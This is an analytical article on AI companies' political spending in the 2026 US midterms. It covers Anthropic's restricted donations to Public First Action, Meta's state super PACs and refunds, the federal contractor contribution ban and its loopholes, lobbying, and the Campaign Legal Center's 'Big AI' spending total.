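When Anthropic made its first gift to Public First Action, Bloomberg, The Washington Post and many other outlets assumed that the money would pay for election ads. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* later reported that Anthropic had barred the group from using the money to influence federal elections. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had corrected the earlier coverage. Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors.

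The misunderstanding probably helped Public First Action by making it look like a serious counterweight to Leading the Future, backed by a fast-growing company that might give many millions more. That impression could attract other donors and reassure politicians who wanted stricter rules. Transformer suggested that without Anthropic's money for elections, the group might be "less a competitive counterweight than a paper tiger."

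That prediction was wrong, because the group found other money. In June it said it had raised more than $80 million. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given nothing since its first $20 million (*AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026), so at least $60 million had come from others. By November, according to Koltai's figures, the nonprofit had passed $24.3 million to its three super PACs, an amount the other donations could easily have covered. Public First's network spent about $23 million in the primaries. Sledge puts the two networks' combined primary spending at $50.7 million, which leaves about $27 million for Leading the Future's side, so the two sides spent fairly similar amounts.

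Anthropic's gifts may still have helped indirectly with elections. Each dollar it gives for public education frees another donor's dollar for ads. The gifts could also help Public First Action stay within the tax rules, which usually require a 501(c)(4) to keep election work below half of its spending. Suppose the group spent Anthropic's $40 million on education, $24.3 million on its super PACs and nothing else. Elections would be 38% of its spending, within the usual limit. Without Anthropic's money, it would have to find at least $24.3 million elsewhere for education to give the super PACs the same amount.

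It can also be hard to tell education from electioneering. Public First Action ran ads saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking people to call him about AI safeguards. Since the ads didn't tell anyone how to vote, they don't necessarily count as political activity under the tax rules.

Most of the election money on this side is harder to trace than Leading the Future's, because the super PACs list only Public First Action as the source of the $24.3 million. The exceptions are donations made directly to the Public First super PAC. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million, according to Axios.

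Anthropic's staff can also give through AnthroPAC, an employee-funded PAC that the company registered on April 3, 2026. It accepts up to $5,000 per person a year and plans to support candidates of both parties, according to *Anthropic Launches “AnthroPAC,” Escalating Its Role in US AI Politics* (Oramas, 2026). The company's leaders don't all give to the same causes. Co-founder Tom Brown gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, according to *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* (Shultz, 2026).

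### Meta's own super PACs

Meta shares Leading the Future's concern about a patchwork of state AI laws, but it funded its own groups instead. In 2025 it gave $45 million to the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million to Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California. The $65 million was Meta's largest election investment up to that point, and more than any single donor has given Leading the Future.

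The American Technology Excellence Project funds two other groups, Forge the Future Project for Republicans and Making Our Tomorrow for Democrats, so press reports describe $65 million spread across four super PACs. ProPublica's *Forge the Future Project* records $2.8 million in contributions to the Republican group, whose stated purpose is to support or oppose state and local candidates.

Republican strategist Brian Baker leads the American Technology Excellence Project, and the Democratic firm Hilltop Public Solutions helps manage it, according to Quartz (2025). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, hired Baker before the 2024 election to improve his relations with Republican officials. Baker described the group's goal as electing "state legislators who will champion our tech future."

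Meta had good reasons to want separate groups. Leading the Future mostly backs candidates for Congress, but until Congress overrides state AI laws, a company that dislikes them also needs allies in state legislatures. Meta's groups backed candidates of both parties in the primaries, particularly in states considering AI laws or pauses on new data centers. In California, Meta's group spent about $1.2 million supporting Xavier Becerra, the Democratic nominee for governor.

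Controlling the groups also lets Meta choose candidates with its other interests in mind. On its political engagement page, Meta calls for laws that would make app stores verify users' ages and get parents' approval before a child downloads an app. That would shift work from Meta to the companies that run app stores, including Google. A super PAC representing the whole industry would be unlikely to take Meta's side on this issue.

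The American Technology Excellence Project then refunded Meta $22 million in July and August 2026, and the California group refunded it $3 million in August, according to *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026), which relies on New York Times reporting. That left $23 million with the first group and $17 million with the second. A spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" and wouldn't explain them. Growing public anger at AI is one possible reason, but Meta may simply have found fewer state races worth entering after the primaries.

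### The ban on federal contractors

Federal law bars government contractors from giving to super PACs, and several of the eight companies sell to the government. The statute (Counsel Stack, *Contributions by Government contractors*) covers anyone with a federal contract for goods, services or property if money from Congress pays for at least part of it. The ban begins when negotiations start and lasts until the work is finished or the negotiations end, whichever is later.

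The FEC's *Federal government contractors (2024)* explains that contractors may not even promise a contribution, and nobody may ask them for one. If the $125 million that Leading the Future announced included commitments to its super PACs, those commitments couldn't lawfully have come from a contractor. The ban doesn't apply to state and local elections, so it wouldn't have stopped Meta from funding groups that work only in those races. It also doesn't apply to a contractor's officers, employees and shareholders when they spend their own money, so Greg Brockman, Amodei and Musk can give regardless of their companies' contracts.

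The ban has no exception for small contracts. When the FEC acted against the oil company Marathon, the company argued that its federal contract was tiny compared with its revenue. The agency rejected that argument, along with the argument that the ban is unconstitutional when applied to super PACs, according to Akin Gump (2022). The D.C. Circuit (2015), a federal appeals court, upheld the ban but noted that the contractors who sued were not challenging its use against super PACs. A company could still bring that challenge, though few would want to go first.

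Large companies have an easier way around the ban. In 2012, Chevron gave $2.5 million to a Republican super PAC while a subsidiary, Chevron U.S.A., held federal contracts. The FEC treated the two as separate legal entities and found that the parent was not a contractor. Commissioners dismissed a complaint about the donation by a 5–1 vote, according to Inside Political Law (2014). A parent company can therefore give if it holds no federal contracts itself and has enough money from sources other than its contractor subsidiary. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen said the decision "essentially guts the law," in the Washington Examiner's *Millions in possibly illegal contributions have flooded politics this year*.

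How much the ban explains therefore depends on which legal entity signs the contracts:

- Microsoft Corporation itself signed the Pentagon's large cloud computing agreement in 2022, so the ban clearly applies to it.
- Amazon and Google signed the same agreement through subsidiaries. Their parent companies may be free to give if they hold no contracts of their own.
- OpenAI's 2025 Pentagon award, worth up to $200 million, went to a subsidiary called OpenAI Public Sector. OpenAI might be able to use the same exception.
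- SpaceX, which owns xAI, is a major contractor for NASA and the Pentagon.
- Meta and Nvidia do less business directly with the government, but a single small contract would be enough to trigger the ban.

Anthropic won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, so the contractor ban applied when it made its first gift to Public First Action. The Pentagon said in late February 2026 that it was labeling the company a supply-chain risk, and by April the contract had been canceled. Yet Anthropic's July 2026 announcement says neither gift can be used in federal, state or local races, which is stricter than the contractor ban, since that never covered state and local elections. Anthropic may have wanted a wide margin of safety, or it may have had other reasons for keeping company money out of campaigns.

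Fear of punishment is a weaker explanation. The FEC fined the Hamilton Company just $56,000 over a $300,000 gift to a super PAC in the 2020 elections, according to the Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole banning federal contractors*. By October 2026 four of the agency's six seats were vacant, so it lacked the four votes it needs to act on a complaint. But a company with billions of dollars in government business has more to lose than a fine, and its lawyers would probably advise against a legally doubtful gift.

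### Other reasons to stay away

Anthropic gave nothing to Leading the Future because it disagreed with the group over policy, and it funded the other side. Policy disagreement doesn't explain why Meta is missing, since Meta opposes many of the same state laws as Leading the Future. Election records don't show whether Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Nvidia disagreed with the group enough to refuse it money. Some Google employees gave to the Public First super PAC, but their donations are no better evidence of Google's position than OpenAI employees' donations are of OpenAI's.

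Companies that sell to the public may have stayed away to protect their reputations. Google and Amazon have hundreds of millions of customers they could offend, while a venture capital firm has few. Brockman's gift caused trouble for OpenAI even though the company hadn't paid it. But the backlash better explains staying away in 2026 than in August 2025, when Leading the Future had not yet attacked anyone and the similar cryptocurrency campaign looked like a success.

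Lobbying may have made a super PAC seem unnecessary to the largest companies. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, and that Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most. That total is about two and a half times what Leading the Future's super PACs received from donors that year. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counts more than 3,500 people who lobbied on AI in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists.

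A company can lobby for a specific change to a bill, while a super PAC can only help elect someone who might later vote the way the company wants. Lobbying also attracts less attention than an attack ad. But the two work well together, as Meta's spending shows, so a large lobbying budget doesn't by itself explain why a company avoided super PACs.

Companies can also work through trade associations. Meta's 2025 membership list includes well over 100 groups, among them the AI Infrastructure Coalition, the Data Center Coalition, NetChoice and TechNet. These associations can argue for light AI rules without putting one company's name on the message.

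### Gifts that would not appear

Any of the eight companies absent from the filings could still have given privately to Build American AI, a part of the network that seems to have raised millions of dollars in 2025 from unidentified donors.

The contractor ban forbids gifts "for any political purpose," but a contractor can argue, as Anthropic in effect does, that paying a nonprofit to educate the public about policy is different from paying for a campaign. Microsoft, for example, couldn't give $10 million to Leading the Future, but might lawfully give it to Build American AI for ads about a national AI law. Craig Holman of Public Citizen told the Washington Examiner that earmarking such a gift for a super PAC would still break the law, but that the FEC tends to "look the other way" when contractors give indirectly.

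But the opportunity to give isn't evidence that a company gave. In May 2026, The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* named as funders two companies that no public record shows giving anything. OpenAI has denied giving to the nonprofit, and the only real reason to doubt the denial is that the nonprofit's director has sent conflicting messages. There is even less evidence that the other seven companies gave.

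Build American AI is also one of several groups companies could give to privately. In March 2026 a former Trump aide launched the Innovation Council, which planned to spend $100 million promoting the administration's AI agenda, according to Bloomberg Government's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026). It is also a 501(c)(4). A company that wanted lighter AI rules and good relations with the White House might have preferred it to Leading the Future.

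### Adding up "Big AI"

Campaign Legal Center treats donors on both sides as one group. Its case study *The AI Industry's Influence Operation*, published on September 29, 2026, defines "Big AI" as a very small set of companies, executives and investors who expect to profit from AI and want a say in how the government regulates it. It reports that this group gave more than $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits before the midterms, and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Altman, Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz among the donors.

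The study mainly argues that concentrated wealth lets a handful of donors decide which candidates have enough money to compete. Officials who win with their help may feel obliged to them, and the public has no comparable way to be heard. The study cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area. It recommends stronger disclosure rules, better enforcement of the separation between super PACs and candidates, and ultimately an end to unlimited election spending by companies and billionaires.

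Much of this argument holds whichever side a donor is on. In Manhattan, the two networks spent so much on Alex Bores's race that it must have been hard for anyone to raise another subject. The opposing donors also don't represent the full range of public opinion. Leading the Future supports building data centers, and the priorities Anthropic shares with Public First Action don't include limiting them. The 70% in Gallup's poll had no large AI donor on their side.

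The $180 million total is a misleading measure of what the industry wants. The study describes it as "an open effort to elect candidates who will advance their preferred policies." But Anthropic's $40 million may not be used to elect anyone, and Anthropic largely favors the policies Leading the Future was set up to stop. The FEC filings also show no super PAC gift from OpenAI, which the study names as a donor.

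Known gifts of about $76 million to Leading the Future's network, $65 million from Meta and $40 million from Anthropic add up to about $181 million, very close to the study's figure. If the Campaign Legal Center reached its total this way, about 78% came from donors who want lighter rules and 22% from one that wants stronger ones. The total would also include $25 million that Meta got back, a return that became public only in October. Without that money, the total falls to about $156 million, and Anthropic's share rises to 26%.

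Adding the two sides together hides both this imbalance and the contest between them. The two networks spent $21.3 million on Bores's race, most of it supporting him, but a reader who saw only the total might conclude that the industry had united to defeat him.

Leading the Future wrongly presents its own side as the whole AI industry. Its launch press release carried the headline "AI Industry Launches 'Leading the Future,'" which suggests that the industry as a whole was behind the group. In July 2026 its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told Axios that it was building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions," which suggests that its opponents are against innovation. By then Anthropic, which builds some of the most advanced AI models in the world, was funding Leading the Future's main opponent.
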